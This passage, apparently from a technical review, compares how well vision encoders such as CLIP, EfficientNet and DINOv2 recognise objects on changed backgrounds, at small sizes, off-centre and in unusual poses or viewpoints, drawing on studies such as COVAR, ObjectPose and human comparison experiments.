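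### Whether larger encoders help

Agarwal and colleagues argue that increasing model size alone can't stop models from relying on backgrounds, because background-driven errors remain common in the largest encoders. The three LAION-2B models are the best test of this because they share training data, patch size and input width, while ViT-bigG/14 has about six times as many parameters as ViT-L/14.

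From the smallest to the largest of the three encoders, background-driven errors stayed at 6.8 per 100 on new backgrounds and rose from 11.6 to 12.9 per 100 on new viewpoints. The drop from new backgrounds to new viewpoints was nearly the same for ViT-L/14 (27.5 points) and ViT-bigG/14 (27.4 points), although ViT-bigG/14 has six times as many parameters.

On smaller objects, the largest encoder made fewer background-driven errors, 21.7 per 100 compared with 24.8. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in its total errors, which was 3.4 per 100. Adding parameters therefore helped somewhat on small objects, so the claim that larger models alone can't help is too strong.

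Small differences in the table mean little. COVAR's 396,000 pictures come from only 1,650 original photographs, and a model probably tends to get versions of the same photograph right or wrong together. In the worst case, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. ViT-H/14's slightly lower viewpoint score could easily be due to chance.

Larger encoders seem to be better at recognizing objects in pictures rotated in the image plane, but only slightly better at recognizing them from new viewpoints. For models trained on DataComp-1B, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raised accuracy by 10.8 points on upside-down pictures, 10.0 on rotated ones and 2.6 on new viewpoints. The corresponding gains for OpenAI's models were 11.7, 6.6 and 0.6 points.

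Changing the training data had a larger effect in some cases. With ViT-H/14, moving from LAION-2B to the more strictly filtered DFN-5B raised accuracy by 5.8 points on new viewpoints and 7.2 on smaller objects. DFN-5B also has more images, so the gains could come from the filtering, the extra images or both. DFN-2B and LAION-2B each have about 2 billion images. ViT-L/14 models trained on the two datasets had similar accuracy on new backgrounds, but the DFN-2B model was 4.2 points less accurate on new viewpoints. It made fewer background-driven errors on smaller objects, 20.4 per 100 compared with 24.8.

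### Patch size

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend smaller patches. Results from the DataComp-1B models strongly support this. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 were equally accurate on new backgrounds, but ViT-B/32, whose patches are twice as wide, made 10.4 background-driven errors per 100, compared with 6.3 for ViT-B/16. On smaller objects, it made 38.4, compared with 22.2.

The OpenAI pair is less convincing evidence for smaller patches, since ViT-B/32 had the lower background share in seven of COVAR's eight subsets. The model with smaller patches did better only on smaller objects. Smaller patches therefore seem to help reliably with small objects, but not in general.

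### A check on 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested a similar claim on 194 public CLIP-style models. In its hardest test, UrbanCars, each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must classify the car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The score is the model's accuracy on the combination of car type, scene and second object, out of eight, where it does worst.

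Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in encoder size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 pairs. Its UrbanCars score was higher in 12 pairs and lower in 13, and averaged 4.2 points lower overall. Across all the models, the UrbanCars score had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.05) and a moderate one with the number of training images (0.41).

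This fits Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that more parameters don't reliably help, but it is poor evidence that they hurt, because the scores vary too much. Among the LAION-2B models, ViT-L scored 72.8%, ViT-H 48.8%, ViT-g 70.0% and ViT-bigG 78.4%. With only two possible answers, a slight bias towards "country car" can sharply lower accuracy on one of the eight combinations even if the model relies on the scene no more than before.

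The correlation between parameters and accuracy was 0.52 when the scene and the second object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the scene conflicted, 0.25 when only the second object did, and 0.16 when both did. Larger models gained almost as much on cars in the wrong scene as on cars with no conflicting cues, so the main obstacle was the misleading second object, not the scene. CCI would usually count an error caused by that object as foreground-driven.

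The two studies' patch-size results agree on average but not for individual models. Going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered the UrbanCars score in six of seven pairs, by 6.8 points on average. The exception was the DataComp-1B pair, which gave the strongest evidence for small patches on COVAR. The OpenAI pair barely differed on most of COVAR, but its UrbanCars score fell by 21.6 points with the larger patches. The better patch size evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

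### How far to trust the generated pictures

COVAR's pictures are artificial, and its viewpoint changes are the least certain part. Zero123+ has to generate the sides of the object that the photograph didn't show, so some errors may be reasonable responses to a distorted animal. Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people to rate how well the Emu2 background edits preserved the object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5. They did not measure how often people could name the objects in the new viewpoints or at the smallest sizes, so it is unknown how far a score of 34% falls below human accuracy.

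The best encoders score about 88% on ObjectNet's real photographs, while the best of the 18 models reached 36.7% on COVAR's generated new viewpoints. ObjectNet's shorter list of possible answers and its ordinary side views explain some of the difference, and artefacts in the generated views are another likely reason.

Tests on real photographs give some support for the ordering of the factors. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with other ImageNet models using pictures labelled by factor. After accounting for overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than the others on unusually small and unusually large objects, worse on unusual poses and about the same on backgrounds. CLIP models can do better than other models on small objects and still do worse on them than on easier pictures, so this result is compatible with COVAR, where small objects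 are hard for every model.

### Object size and position on mismatched backgrounds

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied the object's size, position and background together. They cut the object out of each ImageNet picture along its bounding box and filled the hole with a program that continues the surrounding scenery. They then pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from another class.

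The table shows results for centred objects. The CLIP model is OpenAI's ViT-B, later fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet alone.

| Object width (picture is 224 pixels wide) | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, other background | CLIP ViT-B, own background | CLIP ViT-B, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 8.7% | 44.8% | 7.2% |
| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 28.6% |
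| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71.3% | 46.4% |

When the background changed, the CLIP model scored 25 points lower on the largest objects and 38 points lower on the smallest. This matches COVAR's pattern and doesn't depend on an attribution method, so it strengthens the case that shrinking the object makes the background matter more.

The CLIP model was 5 to 7 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on the objects' own backgrounds but no better on other backgrounds. Because the CLIP model was fine-tuned on ImageNet, this result is weak evidence about zero-shot CLIP, but it fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary photographs can bring back shortcuts that pretraining had weakened.

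Object position affected the CLIP model less than object size did. Moving the smallest objects from the centre to the corner of their own background lowered its score by 5.4 points, compared with less than one point for the largest objects.

Fatima and colleagues also showed that a fairly small network can learn to handle small objects on the wrong background. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from all 12 combinations of size, position and background. Accuracy on the smallest centred objects on other backgrounds rose from 11.8% to 54.6%. The ResNet-50 was evidently limited more by its training pictures than by its number of parameters. Part of the gain may be specific to the test, though, because the test pictures had the same pasted rectangles as the training pictures.

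An object's position can matter more when a picture contains several objects. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP-style models on photographs of a small object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, asking them to pick the caption that named both. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was right on 62.9% of the pictures when the small object was near the centre and 31.9% when it wasn't, compared with 94.2% and 76.7% for ViT-L/14. When Chew and colleagues instead pasted single small objects of fixed size onto textured backgrounds, the gap was only 3.4 points for ViT-B/32 and 4.5 for ViT-L/14. In this second test, the larger encoder was more accurate both near the centre and away from it, but it was no less sensitive to position.

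Chew and colleagues traced the problem to the class token, which draws mostly on the centre of the picture even when other patches still carry information about an object at the edge. They blocked the class token's attention to itself and shared that weight among the patches, without retraining. Accuracy on off-centre objects rose by 17.3 and 14.7 points for two ViT-B/32 models, but by only 0.6 and 2.9 points for two ViT-L/14 models. The larger encoders' remaining errors on off-centre objects must therefore have another cause, which the experiment doesn't identify.

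## Recognising rendered objects in unusual poses

COVAR's new viewpoints came from an image generator that had to guess what the far side of each object looked like. Rendering avoids this guesswork because software computes the picture from a 3D model that already includes every side. It also lets an experimenter turn an object without changing its surroundings, lighting or size.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 30 objects from ImageNet classes that matter for driving, such as school buses, fire engines and traffic lights, on a plain grey background. To check that the pictures were realistic enough, they first tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, on ordinary views of the objects. It got 83.2% right, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet's own photographs. They then gave each object a random angle, position and distance from the camera.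 For the median object, Inception-v3 got 3.09% of these pictures right.

That figure exaggerates the effect of pose, because the object's distance from the camera varied too. In the ordinary views, the camera was 4 to 8 units from the object, while in the random pictures the object could be 28 units back. At least 70% of the random pictures therefore showed the object smaller than any ordinary view did. Most correct answers were for objects close to the camera.

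A second experiment changed one property at a time, starting from random pictures that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. Turning the object to a random angle about its vertical axis caused an error 69% of the time, and tipping it forwards or rolling it sideways did so more than 80% of the time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. The poses that Inception-v3 recognised formed small clusters among many failures, so a random starting pose was often close to one that it misclassified. Ordinary upright views are probably more stable.

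Alcorn and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding pictures of the 30 objects in misclassified poses to ImageNet's training set and retraining AlexNet, an older network. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. AlexNet had learned what those particular vehicles look like from all sides, but this helped little with other vehicles. The added pictures showed many poses but only one 3D model per class.

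### ObjectPose

Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny built a cleaner test called ObjectPose for *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, which also included the grey-background experiment described earlier. They used 17 objects, including a jeep, a cannon, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, and kept each one's size and position fixed. Starting from the upright pose, they turned each object in two-degree steps about one axis at a time, leaving out rotations that produce ordinary views, such as turning a truck to show its side.

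Abbas and Deny rendered 17 objects at 180 angles in each of three rotations, against three backgrounds, which gave 27,540 pictures. Two of the backgrounds were photographs that suited the object, such as a road for a jeep, and the third was plain grey. The 1,683 pictures within 10 degrees of upright counted as usual poses, and the other 25,857 as unusual ones. Abbas and Deny kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so pose is the most likely reason for any large drop in accuracy.

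The 38 networks tested had 22 million to 645 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 3.6 billion images. Every network did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 points (29.5 on average). EfficientNet-L2 had the smallest drop. It was trained with a method called Noisy Student on ImageNet and 300 million automatically labelled images from Google's JFT collection.

The table compares the networks that best show what parameters and data contributed.

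| Network | Parameters | Training images | Result on ObjectPose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 1 million | In the low-scoring group of networks trained on ImageNet alone |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 307 million | 14 million | In the group above that |
| EfficientNet-B7, Noisy Student | 66 million | 300 million | About level with many networks pretrained on 14 million images |
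| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 480 million | 300 million | Best of the 38 |
| SWAG (three networks) | 305 to 645 million | 3.6 billion | Among the best, but not ahead of EfficientNet-L2 |

The two ViT-L/16 networks have the same number of parameters, and the one trained on more images did better, although it also takes larger pictures. The two EfficientNets were trained on the same images by the same method, but only the larger one clearly benefited from having 300 million of them. The smaller one took wider pictures (600 pixels compared with 475), so low resolution doesn't explain its lower score. A network therefore seems to need both many images and enough parameters to learn from them, though the evidence about parameters comes mainly from the one pair of EfficientNets.

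Meta trained the SWAG networks on Instagram photographs labelled by hashtag. They had 12 times as many training images as EfficientNet-L2 but did no better. Abbas and Deny point to a difference in training. Noisy Student, the method used to train EfficientNet-L2, altered images heavily, including by rotating and slanting them, while SWAG's training only cropped and mirrored them. Rotating a photograph may stop a network from relying on a bus's wheels being at the bottom, though it can't show the network the bus's underside.

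The CLIP models were the main exception to the benefit of more data. They were trained on 400 million images, but their accuracy fell sharply on unusual poses. Abbas and Deny note that these models, unlike the Noisy Student and SWAG networks, were not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Model size may matter as much, since the three CLIP encoders have only 25 to 86 million parameters, and the EfficientNet, with 66 million, also gained little from its data. Prompts that described the object as "upside-down" or "flipped" helped CLIP slightly on rotated objects but did worse than the standard set of prompts on upright ones.

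Some of the remaining errors are hard to excuse. EfficientNet-L2 labelled a cannon turned by 90 degrees as a harp or a guillotine, and a tank as a shield. It also called a hammerhead shark a tiger shark when the hammer was out of view, but a person would probably do the same. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) measured how stable encoders' vectors are across viewpoints. It separates "accidental" views, which hide an object's structure, from views that are only uncommon. ObjectPose includes both, so even people may not be able to reach perfect accuracy on it.

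### Rotation angle and object size

All 38 networks did worst when the object was about 90 degrees from upright. A likely reason is that an upside-down bus keeps its long outline, whereas a bus standing on end may show only its roof or underside. Objects turned within the picture plane, with the background left upright, were only slightly easier for most networks. The Noisy Student networks did very well when the whole picture was rotated, which was common in their training, but less well when only the object turned.

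Abbas and Deny then combined changes, using grey backgrounds throughout. Turning the object about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than turning it about one. Shrinking the object alone hurt most networks severely but the best ones only slightly. Some errors on small objects in COVAR could have come from the surrounding scene, but these images had no scene, so many networks evidently have trouble with small objects themselves.

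With rotation and smaller size together, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points below its level on upright objects of normal size. The best network still got about 75% right. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the combined accuracy well:

accuracy when rotated and smaller = accuracy when rotated × accuracy when smaller.

If a network gets 80% of rotated objects right and 90% of small ones, the rule predicts 72% on objects that are both rotated and small. This means the two changes cause errors roughly independently. If the rule also held for more factors, a network that is 95% accurate when any one of five factors changes would be only 77% accurate when all five change together. Nobody has checked the rule that far, and the smallest objects were close to the limit of what Abbas and Deny could recognise themselves.

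### Backgrounds that help weak networks and hurt strong ones

Two more experiments help explain why the grey background hurt most networks but helped the best ones.

Abbas and Deny ran two experiments on the effect of the background. In the first, they compared turning the object against an upright background with turning the whole picture. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the best networks, including the Noisy Student and SWAG ones, did better when it turned with the object. In the second, they kept the object upright and turned only the background. Weaker networks lost some accuracy, and the best ones were unaffected.

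The simplest reading is that weaker networks use the road as evidence for the jeep, and a sideways road is poorer evidence, while larger networks trained on more images recognise the jeep from its shape alone. Abbas and Deny suggest instead that the mismatch between an upright scene and a tilted object makes the best networks less accurate. Their result with the turned background counts somewhat against this, since that picture is mismatched too and the best networks classified it without trouble. The mismatch may still matter when the object is already hard to recognise.

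Rotated training pictures can't fully explain Noisy Student's preference, because SWAG's networks showed the same preference without them. The change of cue is therefore associated with large networks and very large datasets, at least in this collection. It is also limited to backgrounds that suited the object. On the hard backgrounds in CounterAnimal, much larger CLIP models still did worse.

### Real photographs from several sides

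To test whether the results hold for real photographs, Abbas and Deny used CO3D, a collection of videos that workers made by walking around everyday objects. They took 1,000 frames for each of ten classes, including bicycles, toilets and bananas, and compared the networks' accuracy on these frames with their accuracy on ImageNet-V2's pictures of the same classes, most of which show typical views. On average, accuracy was 5.2 points lower on CO3D. Two CLIP models, the smaller Noisy Student network and one of the SWAG networks had nearly the same accuracy on both.

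Three of these four had no such success on ObjectPose, so the CO3D result is weak evidence that networks can handle any pose. A video made by walking around a toilet shows it from the front, side and back, but never from below or tipped over. The workers also filmed the objects in their normal surroundings. The smaller drop still suggests that by 2022, networks trained on hundreds of millions of images could already handle the viewpoints a person normally has when walking through a room.

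### People and models on the same pictures

Abbas and Deny had no human scores for ObjectPose, so they couldn't tell how many of the errors were reasonable. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and models on the same pictures. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, each in 180 random rotations, and ran EfficientNet-L2 on all of them. For each object they kept the upright view, one rotated view that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The model got every rotation of six objects right, so the final set had 147 pictures, 51 upright and 96 rotated.

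Each picture came with two possible answers, the correct one and a wrong one. The wrong one was EfficientNet-L2's own answer or, if the model had been right, its next most likely answer. The 24 people first saw each picture briefly, half of them for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a flickering pattern that cut visual processing short. They then answered again with the picture left on the screen, taking about two seconds on average.

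| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| SWAG, the best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
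| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing gives 50% on this test, so the scores overstate how many objects the networks recognise. A network that recognised 40% of the rotated objects and guessed on the rest would score 70%, about the same as SWAG. People made almost no errors when they had enough time, but did about as well as the networks when limited to 40 milliseconds.

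Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar errors. Ollikka and colleagues compared errors using a measure of agreement beyond chance,

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) ÷ (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>),

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of the pictures by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agreed on 79%, κ would be 0.5.

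The vision-only networks agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people who had 40 milliseconds to look. All five networks chose "matchstick" for a rotated stretcher, probably because of its thin legs, while most people chose correctly. People had more trouble with a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade, which the networks recognised. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, but they base this on individual examples and didn't vary texture and shape separately.

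### Pictures chosen by one network's errors

The test was designed so that EfficientNet-L2 got almost half of the rotated pictures wrong, which could make other networks look worse than they are. The five vision-only networks averaged 80.0% on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. People did equally well on both.

Ollikka and colleagues therefore also compared people and networks on the first group alone. People were nearly perfect, and SWAG, again the best vision-only network, scored 82%. Because the networks tend to share errors, choosing pictures that one of them got right probably makes the test easier for the others. That makes the remaining gap strong evidence that people were better than these networks. However, the wrong answer choices still came from EfficientNet-L2 and may have misled similar networks more than they misled people.

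EfficientNet-L2 got about 15% of random poses wrong, according to Ollikka and colleagues, but those failures make up 47% of the rotated test pictures. Weighting the pictures it got right by 85% and those it got wrong by 15% roughly corrects for this, and raises the five networks' average from 67% to about 76%. This reduces the gap to people by less than a third.

Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, do not describe any such selection based on a network's errors. They rendered 176 objects from 16 categories and showed them to 15 people for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a coloured mask. People were more accurate than the networks at every rotation, and both did worst when the objects were seen from the top or bottom. People and networks again made different errors.

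This second study also looked at why some networks did better. Network size explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy, the number of training images about 15% and the type of training about 20%. The results fit ObjectPose's finding that data matter, but suggest a smaller role for network size than ObjectPose did. The difference could be due to the choice of networks, since a benefit that appears only when data and network size increase together is hard to detect when each is analysed separately.

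By contrast, Ollikka and colleagues saw little effect of training-set size. Their best vision-only network was trained on 3.6 billion images but scored only 3 points above the average. Their test was poorly suited to detecting such an effect, because it included only five networks and used pictures chosen to be difficult for a network.

Networks have done better on some other kinds of unusual picture. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models match or slightly beat people on synthetic distortions, such as breaking a picture into a mosaic. Ollikka and colleagues argue that most distortions change local texture, while a new pose rearranges the whole picture.

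### Extra time and typical views

People's accuracy on rotated objects rose by 19 points between 40 and 150 milliseconds, and by another 10 points with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suspect that the brain needs the extra time to gather more evidence or to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A standard image classifier processes every picture in the same number of steps, however difficult it is.

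*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to process images before classification, without retraining the classifier. The generative model TRELLIS builds a 3D version of the object from a single picture and renders it from many angles. The method then uses CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion to score how typical each view looks, and passes the most typical one to the classifier. On rendered objects seen from their worst viewpoints, a fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 62.0%.

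Singhal and colleagues also tested the program on real CO3D frames where the classifier gave the correct class a probability below 0.3, and accuracy rose by 43.8 points. With a cut-off of 0.5, it rose by 26.8 points. These gains overstate the method's benefit, because the frames were chosen for the classifier's failures and almost any other view would have helped. Still, the classifier could recognise many of these objects once it had a typical view, so its parameters already held the information it needed to name them. The method requires a lot of extra computing for every picture.

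### Gemini's score and newer models

Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the only models to come close to human accuracy. Flash scored 97.7% and people scored 98.9%, a difference of about one picture. Flash scored only 4.7 points lower on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had got wrong than on those it had got right, while GPT-4o scored 18 points lower.

Ollikka and colleagues could not explain Gemini's result, because Google had published too little about its training to show whether it had more images, more rotated objects or a better way of using the two answer choices. Multimodal language models receive the choices along with the picture and can check each one against it, whereas the vision-only networks score 1,000 fixed classes. The 3D models were also available online, so Gemini might have been trained on pictures of the same objects.

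The other multimodal models' scores depend partly on the test format. Ollikka and colleagues counted any reply other than the two answers offered as wrong, which may partly explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below chance. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy on the hardest pictures from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun of it or of ObjectPose on models from 2025 or 2026. Gemini 1.5's result suggests current models might have little trouble with these 147 pictures. A convincing rerun would need new 3D objects that have never been online, and enough pictures to tell 98% accuracy from 99%.

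In the closest test of newer models, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, 2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The rotations were quarter, half and three-quarter turns of the flat picture, so the models never had to recognise an object from a new side. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.5% of the pairs of photographs and 92.3% of the pairs of sketches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92.7% and 86.5%. Judging the size of a rotation is harder. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that models usually detect that an object has turned, but open-source models judge how far at close to chance.

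## What frozen encoders retain about pose and viewpoint

Naming an object and judging how far it has turned require different things from an image encoder. For naming, an encoder would ideally be invariant to pose, producing the same vector for a mug whether it is upright or on its side. A robot reaching for the mug needs a pose-aware encoder, whose vector changes with the direction of the handle.

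Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, define the useful kind of change precisely. Let *x* be a picture, *g* a rotation of the object in it, and *f* the encoder. The encoder is "equivariant" if

*f*(*g* · *x*) = ρ(*g*) *f*(*x*),

where ρ(*g*) is a rule for changing vectors that depends only on the rotation. Turning the object then shifts the vector in a predictable way. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(*g*) leaves the vector as it was.

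Training often favours invariance. Methods such as SimCLR train an encoder to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same picture. *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning* (2024) argues that discarding information about the alterations makes the vectors easier to use for classification. Training on captions probably has a similar effect, since few captions mention details such as which way a handle points.

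An encoder can retain both an object's class and its pose, because a vector of several hundred numbers can represent them in different directions. Garrido and colleagues trained one half of the vector to stay constant and the other half to change predictably, and predictions of an object's rotation improved. High accuracy at naming objects therefore doesn't show whether an encoder has retained their pose.

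### Accuracy when the pose changes

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, measured invariance from a classifier's predictions. They placed 3D objects, 50 from each of 54 classes, in front of photographs and varied pose, position, object size, lighting colour and background separately. Eleven pretrained networks first learned the classes from pictures with every factor at its usual value, such as an upright pose, and were then tested on new objects with one factor changed.

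| Factor changed | Average accuracy drop, linear classifier on frozen encoder | Average accuracy drop, whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 points | 50.0 points |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Object size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Pose was by far the hardest factor. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that position and lighting colour are easy because shifting or recolouring a training picture imitates changes in them, while no such edit can show the far side of an object.

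They also concluded that fine-tuning made the networks less robust, which is only partly right. The average drop in accuracy over all five factors rose from 19.8 to 20.4 points, but the masked autoencoder (MAE) alone accounts for the rise. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, and with its frozen vectors it identified only 21% of the objects in their usual setting, so its accuracy could not drop far. Without MAE, fine-tuning lowers the average drop from 21.0 to 19.4 points. The pose drop still grows by about 5 points, mainly because accuracy on upright objects rose. On unusual poses, the other ten networks scored about the same frozen (32.5%) as fine-tuned (33.7%).

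More training images helped a little. Four of the designs came in two versions, one pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and one on ImageNet-21k's 14 million. The larger set cut the average pose drop by about 3 points, both with frozen encoders and after fine-tuning. CLIP, trained on 400 million images, was close to the average of all eleven networks. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested CLIP zero-shot, OpenAI's model fell from 30.1% on usual poses to 16.0% on unusual ones, and a model trained on 2 billion LAION images fell from 31.9% to 15.9%. Five times as many images did not reduce the drop, but this is weak evidence because both models missed more than two thirds of the usual poses.

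Another of their experiments shows that varied training images can backfire. They fine-tuned the networks on data in which only half the classes varied in a given factor. Accuracy on the other classes was then about 50 points lower under that variation, and 60 points lower for pose. Even lighting colour, which had lowered accuracy by 3 points before, produced a gap of 50. The networks probably learned a new shortcut. If only some classes appear under purple light, purple light becomes evidence for those classes. Only classes very similar to the varied ones benefited.

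*Objaverse* repeated the pose test with many more objects. It rendered 47,000 3D objects from 1,156 categories, each in 12 random orientations on a plain background, and had zero-shot CLIP models choose among the category names. "Random rotation" below is accuracy over all views. "Any rotation" is the share of objects a model got right from at least one of the 12 views. Dividing the first by the second gives the last column, the average share of views a model got right for an object it recognised at least once.

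| Model and training set | Random rotation | Any rotation | Views right per recognised object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI, 400 million images | 29.1% | 52.3% | 56% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 24.1% | 46.9% | 51% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 30.6% | 50.5% | 61% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 27.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 32.9% | 52.1% | 63% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 32.3% | 50.1% | 64% |

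The paper treats the gap of 18 to 23 points between the first two columns as evidence that the models are overfitted to standard views. That gap overstates the problem, because a model with 12 attempts will get some objects right by luck, and because nobody could recognise some views, such as a plate seen edge-on. The last column is a better measure of consistency across views. Training on five times as many LAION images raised it by 2 or 3 points. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised it by 9 or 10 points, though L/14 also has smaller patches, and moving from there to ViT-H/14 added only one more point. Even the best model was wrong on about a third of the views of objects it could recognise.

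### How much the vectors move

A vector can change a lot without changing the predicted class, so correct answers are only an indirect sign of invariance. *Not all Views are Created Equal* therefore measured the vectors directly in nine pretrained models. Each view of an object gets an instability score, which is the average cosine distance between its vector and those of neighbouring views. The study counted views with roughly the top 3% of scores as unstable. It used two datasets, one of product models rendered every 5 degrees around a circle and one of real videos from CO3D.

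An algorithm then sorted the unstable views into two clusters. One contained mostly accidental views, such as a painting seen exactly from the side. The other contained rare views, such as a mattress seen from the front, which can look like a closed laptop. More varied training images could help larger models recognize rare views, but no amount of training will let a model see the front of a painting in a picture of its edge.

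The sets of accidental views overlapped moderately across the nine models, averaging 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. For rare views the overlap was only 0.12, so the models were mostly weak on different views. The 0.99 overlap for stable views means little because about 97% of views were stable by definition.

The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on some of the models' frozen vectors, tested on the real videos.

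| Encoder | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| DINOv2 | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| DeiT III | 96.1% | 74.6% | 73.5% |

SigLIP lost almost nothing on rare views but 19 points on accidental ones. On the rendered products, the four models with the most parameters (266 to 878 million) scored 82% to 90% on rare views, and the five with fewer than 90 million scored 73% to 78%. This suggests that size helps with rare views, but the models also differ in training data and method. Each was tested on the views identified as rare from its own vectors, so the test views weren't the same for every model.

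In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested single patches instead of whole images. They stored patch vectors from known views of objects, each labelled with its object class or as background, and then labelled every patch of a new view using its 30 nearest stored vectors. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. In the easiest setting, the stored views were at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and the new views fell between them. In the hardest, only the view at 0 degrees was stored.

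| Encoder | Easiest setting | Hardest setting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

Scores fell most in the first 30 degrees and then levelled off. Only TIPS, another encoder trained on images and text, lost more than 10% of its starting score in a single 15-degree step. All seven encoders are the same size ("B"), so the differences come from training rather than the number of parameters. SigLIP 2 is among the best models at naming ObjectNet's objects, but its patches are among the least useful here, even in the easiest setting.

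Whether the decline is gentle depends on how precise a match the task requires. A patch can be labelled "sofa" by matching it to any part of a sofa. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) required encoders to match the same physical point in two pictures, and accuracy fell quickly as the views moved apart.

DINOv2 looks steady in one of these tests and unsteady in others. When Qiu and colleagues rotated a flat picture and compared its vector with the original's, DINOv2's similarity fell fastest and SigLIP's stayed relatively high. They used the single vector that summarises the whole picture, whereas Lilova and colleagues used patch vectors and moved the camera. A patch on a sofa's arm can keep nearly the same vector from many angles while the summary vector changes a lot, so whether DINOv2 is invariant to viewpoint depends on which vector and which movement are tested.

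### Whether the pose can be read from the vectors

Viewpoint awareness needs a different test, in which a simple predictor estimates the viewing angle from the frozen vectors. The predictor can rely on the object's apparent size or position in the picture. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) removes the position cue by rendering two spheres whose centres land on the same pixels wherever the camera stands. Perspective, shading and shadows still change with the camera.

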